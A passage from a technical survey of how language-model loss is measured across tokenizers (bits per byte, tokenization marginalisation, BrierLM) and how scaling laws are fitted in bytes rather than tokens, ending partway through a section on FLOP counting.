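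They prove that no measure of prediction loss can have all three of these properties: only the true distribution of text gets the best expected score, two systems that give every text the same probability get the same score, and untrained models tie. Untrained models with different tokenizers generally give different probabilities to the same text. A measure with the first two properties depends only on those probabilities and must score different distributions differently, so the untrained models cannot tie. Bits per byte has the first two properties but not the third. Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score would make untrained models tie, but systems that make identical predictions could then get different scores.

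This objection matters less for forecasting than it may seem to. The tokenizer is part of the system people use, and bits per byte correctly measures how well the whole system predicts text, though it would mislead someone who wanted to know how much the network had learned by itself. The untrained gap also can't persist unchanged after training. In the experiments of Limisiewicz and colleagues, good subword models trained with 10²⁰ FLOP scored about 0.95 bits per byte on English, which leaves no room for an advantage of 0.88.

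### One string, many tokenizations

The derivation above used the probability of one token sequence, but a token model can usually produce the same string in several ways. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of a vocabulary containing a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. The string "cab" can then be a single token, or c followed by ab, or ca followed by b, or three separate letters. The model's true probability for the string is the sum over all four:

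P(string) = Σ P(token sequence), over every sequence that decodes to the string

Standard practice scores only the token sequence that the tokenizer produces, which can overstate the loss but never understate it. If that sequence accounts for a share s of the string's total probability, this overstates the loss for the whole string by −log₂ s bits, which is 0.014 bits when s is 99% and 1 bit when s is 50%.

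The number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text, so researchers estimate the sum by importance sampling. They draw tokenizations from a convenient distribution Q, divide the model's probability for each one by its probability under Q, and average the results. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, did this with models they trained on English and German news. Perplexity per word fell by about 0.3% on English news and by up to 1.9% on abstracts of scientific papers. The 1.9% drop, from 179.20 to 175.87, reduces the loss in bits by only about 0.4%.

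Chirkova and colleagues extended the method to models with BPE tokenizers. They tested GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM on texts of 800 tokens, drawing 30 tokenizations of each. These are some of their results in bits per character:

| Model and text | Standard tokenization only | Estimated sum | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 1.1076 | 1.1026 | 0.45% |
| GPT-2, Twitter | 1.9610 | 1.9303 | 1.56% |
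| GPT-2, transcribed speeches | 1.0234 | 1.0029 | 1.99% |
| BLOOM, French | 0.8001 | 0.7993 | 0.10% |
| BLOOM, Basque | 1.2432 | 1.2269 | 1.31% |
| BLOOM, C++ code | 0.6053 | 0.5993 | 0.98% |

The gap was usually below 0.5%, but it was larger for text that was rare in training or had long, complex words. The standard tokenization had a probability above 0.999 for 90% of the words in the Wikipedia sample, and below 0.5 for only 0.7% of them, such as "temnospondyls".

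*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact method for turning a token model into one that predicts bytes or characters. For a given string, the method finds every token sequence that decodes to text beginning with that string and whose last token completes it. For "Hello, worl", one such sequence is "Hello", "," and " world", which runs one character past the string. The total probability of these sequences is the probability that a text begins with the string. Dividing the total for "Hello, world" by the total for "Hello, worl" gives the probability that the next character is "d".

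Even that short string has 36,608 such sequences under GPT-2's tokenizer, so Vieira and colleagues keep only the K most promising groups of sequences at each step. This lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.66 to 0.53 bits per byte on the first 4,000 bytes of a Wikipedia test set, and lowered three other models' scores by 16% to 18%. Vieira and colleagues suggest that the tokenization to which the models assign the highest probability often differs from the standard one for this text.

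These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. The sample is tiny, and the 95% interval for Llama 3.1's standard score runs from 0.59 to 0.74. Sampling error alone does not explain the gap well, since both methods scored the same text and the interval for the new score ends at 0.57. A gap of 0.13 bits per byte comes to about 500 bits over 4,000 bytes, which would leave the standard tokenization with a negligible share of the total probability. Yet Vieira and colleagues themselves observe that probability tends to be highly concentrated on standard tokenizations. Until someone repeats the measurement on more text, 0.1% to 2% seems the more reliable range, though it comes from much smaller and older models.

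The exact approach would be slow for routine use. With K = 2, the 8-billion-parameter model processed 36 bytes per second on one graphics processor, so a million bytes would take almost eight hours. In *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024) use a similar byte-level conversion to combine the predictions of models with different vocabularies.

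A string has only one encoding in bytes, so a byte model's score needs no such correction. Standard scoring therefore puts token models at a slight disadvantage against byte models and BLT. A bias of 1% or 2% can matter in a close comparison. For instance, in Limisiewicz and colleagues' BLT experiments at 10²⁰ FLOP, the best scores with 4-byte and 8-byte patches differed by only 1.6%.

### Context windows should cover equal bytes

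The first bytes of a test passage are harder to predict than later ones because the model has less earlier text to use, so longer passages lower the average loss per byte. If every passage has 2,048 units, a model with 4 bytes per unit is tested on passages of 8,192 bytes, and one with 8 bytes per unit is tested on passages of 16,384 bytes.

Suppose two such models predict equally well, each with a loss of 1.5 bits per byte on the first 1,000 bytes of a passage and 0.9 on the rest. The first model averages 0.973 bits per byte on its test and the second 0.937. The second looks almost 4% better only because the first 1,000 bytes of each passage make up a smaller share of its test.

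Limisiewicz and colleagues avoided this by giving every model 8,192 bytes of context in both training and evaluation. They note that Tao and colleagues matched context in tokens and suggest that this may partly explain why the two groups disagree about whether larger models benefit from longer tokens. The comparison by Shao and colleagues may have a similar problem. Their main vector models had four times the context of their ordinary models, so the vector models had an advantage if the researchers also evaluated them at those lengths.

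Covering more context in the same number of steps can help users, but it is different from predicting better with the same information, and a single average loss mixes the two.

### The byte is an encoding choice

Bits per byte depends on how the text is stored. If someone inserts a zero byte after every byte of a text, a model soon learns the pattern and predicts the added bytes with almost no loss. The total loss is nearly unchanged, but the file is twice as long, so a score of 0.90 bits per byte becomes about 0.45, even though the model is no better at predicting the text. Something close to this happens when software stores English in UTF-16, which uses two bytes per letter, one of them zero.

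This does not affect a comparison between two models on the same file, since both totals are divided by the same number. However, scores cannot be compared across languages or across files with different encodings. UTF-8, the standard encoding for web text, uses different numbers of bytes per character for different scripts, so the 2-megabyte samples in the tokenizer comparison *Tokka-Bench* (2026) contain different amounts of text in each language. Russian text takes more bytes than English, but part of that extra length is easy to predict because the first byte of a Cyrillic letter has only a few possible values. A lower score in Russian than in English is therefore no evidence that a model knows Russian better. The next section gives measured results by language.

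One way to compare losses across languages is to measure them on translations of the same text and divide each loss by the same number. Schaeffer and Koyejo cite 2018 work by Cotterell and colleagues, who divided the loss in each language by the number of characters in the matching English text. This method requires parallel texts and assumes that the translations carry the same information.

### Models that predict vectors

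Bits per byte requires a probability for the text, which some newer models do not provide. In *SONAR-LLM*, Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025) trained several designs on simple children's stories and fitted a scaling law with a loss floor to each. The floor was 1.04 for ordinary token models, 84 for Large Concept Models that use diffusion, and 199 for those that minimize squared distance. The designs cannot be ranked by these numbers, because the last two measure errors in sentence vectors. There is also no fixed conversion factor, since two equally large errors in a vector can change the decoded text by very different amounts.

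SONAR-LLM predicts one vector per sentence but still assigns a probability to the text. During training, the frozen SONAR decoder uses the predicted vector to assign a probability to each token of the real next sentence, given the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the sentence, so the total loss is an ordinary log loss, which one could divide by the number of bytes.

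This works because SONAR-LLM predicts a single definite vector for each sentence. The Continuous Autoregressive Language Models of Shao and colleagues instead produce a random vector at each step. The probability of a group of tokens is the chance that this vector decodes to exactly those tokens, which has no practical formula. The training loss can't replace this probability because it measures distances in a vector space that depends on the autoencoder. However, the models can generate as many samples as an evaluator wants.

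### The Brier score and BrierLM

Shao and colleagues base their evaluation on the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and was first used for weather forecasts. For a predicted distribution P and an actual outcome y, they define it as

Brier(P, y) = 2P(y) − Σ_x P(x)²

Higher is better, and the maximum is 1. The first term rewards giving a high probability to what happened. The second penalises concentrated predictions, which prevents overconfidence from paying off. Suppose that the next word is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has an expected score of 0.58, whereas one that is certain of "tea" gets 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.40. If the score were just the probability of the actual word, the overconfident model would win by 0.70 to 0.58. In general, if Q is the true distribution, the expected score is

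−Σ_x (P(x) − Q(x))² + Σ_x Q(x)²

so it is highest only when P equals Q. Log loss has the same property.

The Brier score is useful here because an evaluator can estimate it from two independent samples, x₁ and x₂, without knowing any probabilities:

Brier(P, y) ≈ 1[x₁ = y] + 1[x₂ = y] − 1[x₁ = x₂]

Each bracket is 1 if the equality holds and 0 otherwise. A sample matches the actual outcome with probability P(y), and two samples match each other with probability Σ P(x)², so the average of this expression is exactly the Brier score. A single estimate is crude, since it can only be 1, 0 or −1, but averaging over many positions in a text gives a precise one.

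To cover more than the next token, Shao and colleagues define Brier-n, which treats a run of n tokens as one outcome and counts a match only if all n agree. BrierLM combines the first four:

BrierLM = 100 × (Brier-1 × Brier-2 × Brier-3 × Brier-4)^(1/4)

Their ordinary models, with 281 million to 849 million parameters, scored between 6.05 and 8.98. Their main vector models scored between 5.72 and 8.53. (A later section covers how much compute each needed.)

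To check the new score, Shao and colleagues computed BrierLM and cross-entropy, the usual log loss, for their ordinary models throughout training. The Pearson correlation was −0.966 and the Spearman rank correlation was −0.991. The correlations are negative because better models have higher BrierLM and lower loss. This is good evidence that BrierLM tracks progress among models that share an architecture, a tokenizer and training data.

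It is much weaker evidence for comparing that family with vector models. Vector models have no computable cross-entropy, so the check could not include them, and they may make different kinds of errors. The Brier score barely changes with how low a probability a model assigns to a rare event. If a model gives the actual token a probability of one in a thousand instead of one in a million, its log loss falls by 10 bits, but the 2P(y) term in the Brier score rises by only 0.002. Two designs with equal BrierLM could therefore differ noticeably in log loss on names, numbers and other rare material.

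The correlation also pools models of different sizes at different stages of training. Both measures improve as models grow and train, so we would expect a high correlation even if the measures disagreed about models of similar quality. The correlation of 0.989 for the vocabulary-normalised loss also came from pooling models of different sizes, and it nearly disappeared within each size. BrierLM has a better theoretical basis as a substitute for log loss, and its correlation may well hold up better among models of similar quality, but Shao and colleagues do not report that correlation.

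BrierLM is also a score per token. All the models in the comparison used the Llama 3 tokenizer, so a run of four tokens covered the same text for each. With longer tokens, a run of four would cover more text and be harder to match, which would bring back the problem that bits per byte solves. Scoring runs of a fixed number of bytes would avoid this.

A stronger test would compare BrierLM with bits per byte across designs that allow both. SONAR-LLM is a good candidate because it predicts vectors and can generate samples, but still assigns probabilities to text.

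## Fitting scaling laws in bytes instead of tokens

Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 1,308 models with input units averaging 1 to 12 bytes, aiming to replace the rule of 20 tokens per parameter with one that holds for any tokenizer. The best amount of English training text was about 60 bytes per parameter at every unit length. This is good evidence for counting training data in bytes, at least within one language. Units of about 4 bytes gave the lowest loss, and the best length fell slowly as compute grew. That trend is much less certain, and extrapolating it to 10²⁵ FLOP gives contradictory answers.

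### How the study varied the input unit

Limisiewicz and colleagues mainly used BLT, which can lengthen its input units, called patches, without enlarging its embedding tables (which store a vector for each vocabulary entry). They trained 988 BLT models with 50 million to 6.7 billion parameters and average patch sizes of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 12 bytes.

Limisiewicz and colleagues used nine compute budgets, from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and at each one combined every patch length with a range of model sizes. At a given budget, patch length and model size determine how much text a run can process. At 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 bytes per patch, for example, their published grid ranges from a main network of 143 million parameters with 899 bytes of text per parameter to one of 2.4 billion parameters with 8.5 bytes per parameter.

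They also trained 320 ordinary models with five tokenizers to check whether the results were specific to BLT. One tokenizer split text into characters (1.01 bytes per token), one was Llama 3's (4.57), and one was SuperBPE (6.16). The other two were Llama 3's with 75% or 90% of its vocabulary blocked, which shortened the average token to 4.16 and 3.71 bytes, respectively. The compute totals still included the compute used for the blocked entries.

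All the English models trained on the same collection of web text, and the researchers compared them in bits per byte on a different one. Every run used the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that this is a weakness. *Dynamic Large Concept Models* (Qu and colleagues) found that the best learning rate is inversely proportional to a network's width, and the widths here differ by a factor of more than six. A single rate probably handicapped some model sizes, which could shift the estimated optimum in either direction.

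### The law for data and model size

For each budget and unit length, Limisiewicz and colleagues plotted loss against the logarithm of the training data in bytes, fitted a parabola, and took its lowest point as the best amount of data, B*. They then fitted a power law to these optima:

B* = B₀ · C^α · T^β

The main network's compute is approximately 6NB/T, so the best model size follows from the same three constants:

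N* = CT / (6B*) = C^(1−α) · T^(1−β) / (6B₀)

N counts only the parameters of the main network, without embeddings, encoder or decoder. Dividing the first equation by the second gives the best number of bytes per parameter:

B*/N* = 6B₀² · C^(2α−1) · T^(2β−1)

The value of β determines whether bytes or tokens are the better unit. If β were 1, the best model size would not depend on T, and the best number of tokens per parameter would be the same for every tokenizer. If β is 0.5, data in bytes and model size both grow with the square root of T, and bytes per parameter stay constant. The fitted values, with 95% intervals in brackets, are:

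| Constant | Patch-based models | Subword models |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.475 (0.467 to 0.483) | 0.501 (0.471 to 0.532) |
| β | 0.479 (0.458 to 0.500) | 0.446 (0.387 to 0.506) |
| B₀ | 11.1 (7.7 to 16.0) | 2.8 (0.7 to 11.0) |

Both estimates of β are close to 0.5 and far from 1. In the patch-based fit, going from 1 to 12 bytes per unit lowers the best number of bytes per parameter by only 10%, while the best number of units per parameter falls by a factor of 13.

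The evidence that the best ratio of bytes to parameters is also constant across compute budgets is weaker. In the patch-based models, the interval for α excludes 0.5, so the best ratio falls as compute grows. At 4 bytes per patch, the published constants give 81 bytes per parameter at 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and 60 at 2 × 10²¹. The interval for the subword models includes 0.5, but it is nearly four times as wide.

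The figure of 60 bytes per parameter comes mainly from a joint fit over all unit lengths at 10²⁰ FLOP. That fit gave 62.1 for BLT's usual patches, 60.0 for patches of fixed length and 58.8 for subword tokens. The power law for subword models gives about 44 for the Llama 3 tokenizer at the same budget, so 60 may be accurate only to within about a third.

The intervals also seem too narrow. In the first version of the work, Limisiewicz and colleagues reported an α of 0.465 and a B₀ of 17.5 for the patch-based models. Both values lie outside the 95% intervals they published three weeks later.

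### Allocating 10²⁰ FLOP

Substituting B = 60N into C = 6NB/T gives C = 360N²/T, or N = √(CT/360). With a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP, the best allocations are:

| Bytes per unit (T) | Main-network parameters | Text | Units | Units per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 billion | 32 billion bytes | 32 billion | 60 |
| 4.57 | 1.13 billion | 68 billion bytes | 14.8 billion | 13.1 |
| 8 | 1.49 billion | 89 billion bytes | 11.2 billion | 7.5 |

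A rule of 20 units per parameter would instead give 0.91 billion parameters and 18.3 billion units in all three rows. The byte-level model would be 73% too large, and the model with 8-byte units would be about 39% too small.

These sizes are slightly idealised because the formula assigns the whole budget to the main network, while the researchers also counted the encoder and decoder. Interpolating in their grid at 60 bytes per parameter gives main networks of about 0.39 billion parameters for T = 1 and 1.0 billion for T = 8.

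### Why 60 bytes is not 20 tokens

The Llama 3 tokenizer averages 4.57 bytes per token, so 60 bytes is about 13 tokens and 20 tokens is about 91 bytes. Limisiewicz and colleagues present their result as a generalisation of the 20-token rule, but the two rules agree exactly only at 3 bytes per token, the bottom of the 3 to 4.5 range they estimate for BPE. The figure of 60 is therefore a new measurement, not a conversion of the old rule into bytes.

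Including embedding parameters in the count would not close the gap. A subword model of the size in the table has about 0.3 billion of them, which would lower its ratio from 13 to about 10.

Differences in data and training recipe probably matter more. Meta's scaling law for Llama 3 recommended about 41 tokens per parameter at a much larger budget, with the same tokenizer. Part of that difference seems to come from the fitting method. Meta fitted a parabola at each budget, as did Limisiewicz and colleagues. Real loss curves are not exact parabolas, so the lowest point of the fitted curve can miss the true optimum. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) refitted Meta's published experiments with a formula for the whole loss surface and found that the parabolas had overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%. Correcting Meta's recommendation for this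 gives roughly 17 tokens, or 77 bytes, per parameter, which is much closer to 60.

The size of this bias depends on the experiment's design. In noise-free simulations, Czech and colleagues fitted parabolas to budgets of up to 10²¹ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²⁴. On the published Chinchilla loss surface, their estimate of the best number of tokens was off by 0.3% with a narrow range of model sizes and 5.1% with a wide one. The error reached 35% on a more lopsided surface when the tested range was also centred in the wrong place.

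Limisiewicz and colleagues tested the same model sizes at every unit length, so the range could not be well centred for every length. At 10²⁰ FLOP, models in the middle of the range had too little data for 1-byte units and too much for 12-byte units. According to the simulations, this kind of error would lead to an overestimate of β. The true value would then be even further from 1, so the argument for using bytes instead of tokens should still hold.

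### The best unit length at each budget

The second law predicts the loss of a model that already has the best balance of size and data:

L* = L₀ · C^γ + F · ln²(C^δ · T / T₀) + E

The first term shrinks as compute grows, and E is the floor. The middle term is a penalty for units that are too short or too long. It is zero when T = T₀/C^δ, so a positive δ means that the best unit gets shorter as compute grows. The fitted constants are:

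| Constant | Patch-based models | Subword models |
|---|---|---|
| L₀ | 3,342 (2,114 to 5,286) | 1,087 (171 to 6,896) |
| γ | −0.206 (−0.217 to −0.195) | −0.181 (−0.226 to −0.135) |
| F | 0.032 (0.030 to 0.035) | 0.058 (0.051 to 0.064) |
| δ | 0.035 (0.022 to 0.047) | 0.129 (0.108 to 0.150) |
| T₀ | 18.2 (10.2 to 32.4) | 1,577 (569 to 4,369) |
| E | 0.703 (0.688 to 0.718) | 0.680 (0.618 to 0.741) |

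The next table compares the best T calculated from these rounded constants with the unit length that actually gave the lowest loss. (For the patch-based models, the researchers' own figures are slightly higher, at 3.69 for 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.33 for 2 × 10²¹.)

| Training compute (FLOP) | Patch-based fit | Best patch length tested | Subword fit | Best tokenizer tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 3.94 | 4 | 5.58 | 4.57 |
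| 2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.84 | 4 | 5.10 | 4.57 |
| 5 × 10¹⁹ | 3.72 | 4 | 4.54 | 4.57 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.63 | 4 | 4.15 | 4.57 |
| 2 × 10²⁰ | 3.54 | 4 | 3.79 | 4.57 |
| 5 × 10²⁰ | 3.43 | 4 | 3.37 | 4.57 |
| 10²¹ | 3.35 | 4 | 3.08 | 4.16 |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 3.27 | 4 | 2.82 | 3.71 |

Patches of 4 bytes performed best at every budget, so the evidence that the best patch size declines with compute comes from the gaps between sizes. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2-byte patches were 0.0153 bits per byte worse than 4-byte patches. That gap shrank to 0.0093 at 10²⁰ and 0.0008 at 2 × 10²¹. Over the same range, the gap between 8-byte and 4-byte patches fell only from 0.0247 to 0.0167.

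Among the subword models, the shortened versions of the Llama 3 tokenizer overtook the original at the largest budgets, but by at most 0.0013 bits per byte. Limisiewicz and colleagues base their case on the intervals for δ, which exclude zero in both families, rather than on differences this small.

They also fitted the formula to patch-based runs of up to 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the losses at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The typical error was 0.0086 bits per byte. A version with a constant best T of 3.73 had an error of 0.0115, and one that ignored unit length had an error of 0.0260. Including unit length clearly helps, but letting the best length change with compute adds much less. The test extrapolates by only a factor of two in compute.

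The decline contradicts Tao and colleagues, who concluded that larger models should have larger vocabularies and hence longer tokens. Limisiewicz and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to embedding tables. In the earlier experiments, longer tokens required larger tables, which are a heavy burden for small models but negligible for large ones. Small models would then do better with short tokens even if length itself made no difference. This explanation is convincing for those experiments, but the extrapolation below suggests that the new subword experiments have a similar problem.

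### Extrapolating to 10²⁵ FLOP

Forecasts and compute thresholds often concern training runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP, 5,000 times the largest budget in the study. Limisiewicz and colleagues do not extrapolate that far, so the figures below are calculated from their published fits.

| Predicted optimum at 10²⁵ FLOP | Patch-based fit | Subword fit |
|---|---|---|
| Best bytes per unit | 2.4 | 0.94 |
| Range if errors in T₀ and δ move together | 2.2 to 2.9 | 0.8 to 1.1 |
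| Range if they are independent | 0.7 to 9.1 | 0.1 to 8.7 |
| Best bytes per parameter at T = 4.57 | 39 (32 to 47) | 45 (22 to 99) |

The narrower ranges for unit length are more realistic because a higher T₀ needs a higher δ to fit the same measurements. For the patch-based models, pairing the two high values or the two low values gives a best T of about 3.7 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The ranges for bytes per parameter pair the errors in B₀ and α in the same way. None of these ranges accounts for errors in the formula.

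The subword fit must be wrong at this scale. The fitted optimal unit length falls below one byte at about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but no text unit in these experiments can be shorter than a byte. The fit also fails for ordinary tokens. With the Llama 3 tokenizer, it predicts a higher loss at 10²⁵ FLOP (about 0.86 bits per byte) than at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP (0.845), with the loss starting to rise just below 10²³ FLOP. More compute cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because a developer could leave the extra compute unused.

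The character-level models, which had a vocabulary of 148,000 entries, are probably part of the reason. They did badly at small compute budgets. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, their best loss was 1.268 bits per byte, against 1.179 for BLT with 1-byte patches. By 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, the difference had narrowed from 0.089 to 0.029. Limisiewicz and colleagues found a similar narrowing between character-level and byte-level versions of the ordinary model, and attribute it to the overhead of embeddings in small networks. In the subword fit, this shrinking disadvantage would appear as a growing advantage for short units. Limisiewicz and colleagues also note that the character models distorted their joint fit at 10²⁰ FLOP, which put the best subword T at 5.36 instead of about 4.1.

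The patch-based extrapolation is more plausible. Refitting without the largest budget gives a best T of 2.6 at 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the 2.4 from the full fit. But a constant optimum of 3.7 fit the data almost as well, so a value between about 2 and 4 seems reasonable. According to the patch-based law, using 4.57-byte units at that scale would raise the loss by only 0.013 bits per byte. That could still matter, because the same law puts the best model only 0.024 bits per byte above the floor.

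Extrapolating bytes per parameter is also risky. Most scaling laws since Chinchilla add one term for model size to another for data. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) raises the sum of these terms to a fitted power, so that the benefit of extra data can depend on model size. On the paper's own runs, the usual formula explained over 99% of the variation in loss within the tested range. But on three larger runs of about 10²² FLOP, its average error was 5.2%, compared with 0.7% for the new formula.

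The best ratio of tokens to parameters is even less stable. In one collection of runs, Videau and colleagues found that the ratio fell as compute grew, and at ten times the largest tested budget, the two formulas' estimates of it differed by a factor of about ten. On their own runs, the new formula implied that the ratio should rise with compute. These experiments did not vary the input unit, so counting data in bytes would not remove this instability.

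### Quality at the same running cost

The best unit for training may not be the best for a model with many users, because longer units reduce the compute needed to process text. Limisiewicz and colleagues therefore compared models trained with 2 × 10²¹ FLOP by the compute they used per byte when running. A 3.3-billion-parameter model with 4-byte patches and a 6.7-billion-parameter model with 8-byte patches both needed about 2.1 × 10⁹ FLOP per byte. The smaller model scored 70.6% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and the larger scored 68.6%.

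This comparison is well controlled. Since the models had equal training budgets and nearly equal costs per byte, they must have been trained on about the same amount of text, roughly 320 billion bytes. That is about 50 bytes per main-network parameter for the larger model and 100 for the smaller. The larger model was therefore closer to the recommended ratio, so a poor balance of size and data is unlikely to explain its lower score.

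The size of the advantage is less certain. Limisiewicz and colleagues originally reported 74.1% and 68.2% for the same pair, a gap of 5.9 points that the revision cut to 2.0. On the easier set of ARC science questions, 8-byte patches did about as well as 4-byte patches, and a 4.1-billion-parameter model with 8-byte patches scored highest. On the harder set, 4-byte patches did better. Developers who expect heavy use might choose longer patches for easy tasks.

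### Other languages and doubled English

Limisiewicz and colleagues compared languages by parity, the number of bytes needed to express something in a language divided by the number needed in English. They trained separate BLT models in five other languages at 10²⁰ FLOP. As a control, they made an artificial version of English by inserting meaningless bytes until the text was twice as long. The patches-per-parameter values below are calculated from their results.

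| Training text | Parity | Best bytes per parameter | Best bytes per patch | Patches per parameter | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 62.1 | 3.71 | 16.7 | 0.960 |
| French | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.16 | 13.9 | 0.795 |
| Vietnamese | 1.4 | 61.2 | 5.11 | 12.0 | 0.602 |
| Arabic | 1.6 | 75.8 | 4.58 | 16.6 | 0.564 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 96.3 | 5.67 | 17.0 | 0.461 |
| Hindi | 2.6 | 95.5 | 8.09 | 11.8 | 0.337 |
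| Doubled English | 2.0 | 91.1 | 6.97 | 13.1 | 0.492 |

Parity explains most of the differences in loss, since multiplying each loss by parity gives values between 0.84 and 0.96 for all six languages. The models therefore needed roughly the same number of bits to encode the same content, although the test texts were not translations of one another.

The best patch length also tends to rise with parity, but the 60-byte rule holds less well across languages. Russian and Hindi needed over 50% more bytes per parameter than English, whereas French and Vietnamese needed about the same. Across the six languages, the best number of bytes per parameter varies by a factor of 1.7 and the best number of patches per parameter by a factor of 1.4. Bytes are clearly better for comparing tokenizers on one language, but neither bytes nor patches give a single ratio for all languages.

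Doubled English helps check the accuracy of these estimates. If only the information in the text mattered, doubling its length should double both the best bytes per parameter and the best patch length. The patch length nearly doubled, rising by a factor of 1.87, but bytes per parameter rose by a factor of only 1.47. Part of the shortfall may be real, because the encoder and decoder had to process twice as many bytes. The rest is probably estimation error, so modest differences between languages could be error too.

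When the researchers trained models on all six languages together, the best number of bytes per parameter was between 69 and 78 for every language. The best patch length still varied, from 3.38 bytes for English to 6.32 for Hindi. An ordinary multilingual tokenizer cannot easily match these lengths. The researchers found that the tokenizers of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and EuroLLM tend to make tokens longer than the optimum in English and Arabic, and much shorter than the optimum in Vietnamese and Hindi.

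### A scaling law for concepts

Qu and colleagues fitted a different law to their Dynamic Large Concept Models, which group tokens into concepts. It has separate terms for the parts of the model that process tokens and the main network that processes concepts:

L = E₀ + A_token / (N(1−P) + t_token)^δ₁ + A_concept · R^γ / (NP + t_concept)^δ₂ + A_data / (D + t_data)^α

N is the total number of parameters, P is the share of them in the main network, D is the number of training tokens, and R is the target number of tokens per concept. The t terms are fitted offsets, and α, γ and the δs are fitted separately from the constants with the same names above. If γ is positive, longer concepts raise the loss, and a larger main network can compensate for this.

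To fit the law, Qu and colleagues trained models of 274 million, 468 million and 833 million parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used targets of 2, 4 and 8 tokens per concept and put 30%, 50% or 70% of the parameters in the main network. The law explained over 98% of the variation in loss across these runs. This is weaker evidence for the law than it may seem, because the fit includes losses from throughout training, and loss falls along a similar curve in almost any run. Qu and colleagues also let the offsets differ between configurations and do not report the fitted constants, so other researchers cannot use the law to make predictions.

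Even without the constants, the formula limits what the best concept length can be. Training compute is roughly 6D × (N(1−P) + NP/R), because the main network runs once per concept. Doubling R therefore allows a main network twice as large for the same compute. If NP grows in proportion to R and the offset is ignored, the concept term changes as R^(γ−δ₂). At fixed compute, longer concepts then always help if γ is smaller than δ₂ and always hurt if it is larger. The law therefore cannot produce an intermediate best length, but Limisiewicz and colleagues found one at every budget.

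The two sets of experiments do not necessarily conflict. Qu and colleagues chose R = 4 because it trained stably and gave sensible-looking segments, not because the law identified it as an optimum. Their units are also much longer. If their tokens average about 4.5 bytes in English, as Llama 3's do, targets of 2 to 8 tokens correspond to roughly 9 to 36 bytes, while Limisiewicz and colleagues went no higher than 12 bytes. The concept models also put 30% to 70% of their parameters in layers that run once per token, while BLT's encoder and decoder are relatively small. A model with more processing at the token level may well tolerate longer units in its main network.

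The studies agree that a scaling law should include both the length and the number of units, and that developers should spend part of the compute saved by longer units on a larger main network. In the byte-based law, quadrupling T roughly doubles the best model size. Qu and colleagues similarly gave their main concept model 2.3 billion parameters, compared with 1.3 billion for an ordinary model that uses about the same compute per token.

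Neither study varied both the tokenizer and the number of tokens per concept, so there is no measured best R for a given T. Limisiewicz and colleagues used no second level of grouping, and Qu and colleagues used a single tokenizer. Both fitted their laws to runs of at most about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. They also left out mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each unit, so it is unclear whether a rule of 60 bytes per parameter should count all of those models' parameters or only the ones used for each unit.

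## Counting parameters and operations when parts of a model run at different rates

The estimate C ≈ 6ND works when every parameter does the same amount of arithmetic for every unit of text. In designs that group bytes or tokens, the main network runs less often than the layers around it, so no single pair of values for N and D describes the whole run. Researchers therefore have to count each part of the model separately and decide which parameters to include. Those who decided differently have disagreed about how large a model should be.

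### Where the six comes from

Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer is multiplying vectors by matrices of parameters. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

The backward pass then computes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It uses every matrix twice, once to find the effect of the matrix's parameters and once to find the effect of its inputs, which is needed for the layer below. Each use takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 6ND for the whole run. Updating the parameters adds little because it happens only once per batch, and a batch held about 524,000 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues'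 experiments.

The formula is accurate only if the model uses each parameter exactly once per token. The embedding table doesn't meet this condition, because the model reads a token by copying one row of the table, without any multiplication. The output head, the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for every vocabulary entry, requires a full multiplication. In a model with separate input and output tables, the input table therefore requires almost no computation, while the output table requires the usual 6 FLOP per parameter.

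The formula also leaves out some of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier ones. Comparing a token with one earlier token takes 2d FLOP, where d is the width of the model's vectors, and adding the earlier token's vector to a weighted sum takes another 2d. In a context of n tokens, the average token has about n/2 earlier ones, so these operations, which don't involve parameters, take about 2dn FLOP per token per layer in the forward pass and 6dn in training.

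A standard layer of width d has 12d² parameters, which require 72d² FLOP per token. With a context of n tokens, attention adds a fraction n/(12d) to this. Kaplan and colleagues ignored it because their models were much wider than n/12. At a width of 4,096, attention adds 17% with a context of 8,192 tokens. With 131,072 tokens, it takes 2.7 times as many FLOP as everything else in the layer.

### A separate count for each module

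The general form adds up the modules:

C ≈ Σ 6 · N_i · U_i + attention

N_i is the number of parameters in module i, and U_i is the number of units it processes during training. For a main network that runs once per concept, U_i is D/R, where R is the average number of tokens per concept. The attention term for a module with L_i layers is 6 · n_i · d_i · L_i · U_i, where n_i is the context length in that module's units. Grouping tokens reduces both n_i and U_i by a factor of R, so the main network's attention term falls by a factor of R².

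The table shows how the count changes for parts of a model that do not run exactly once per token. S is the number of samples drawn at each step.

| Part of the model | Training compute | Effect of using 6ND instead |
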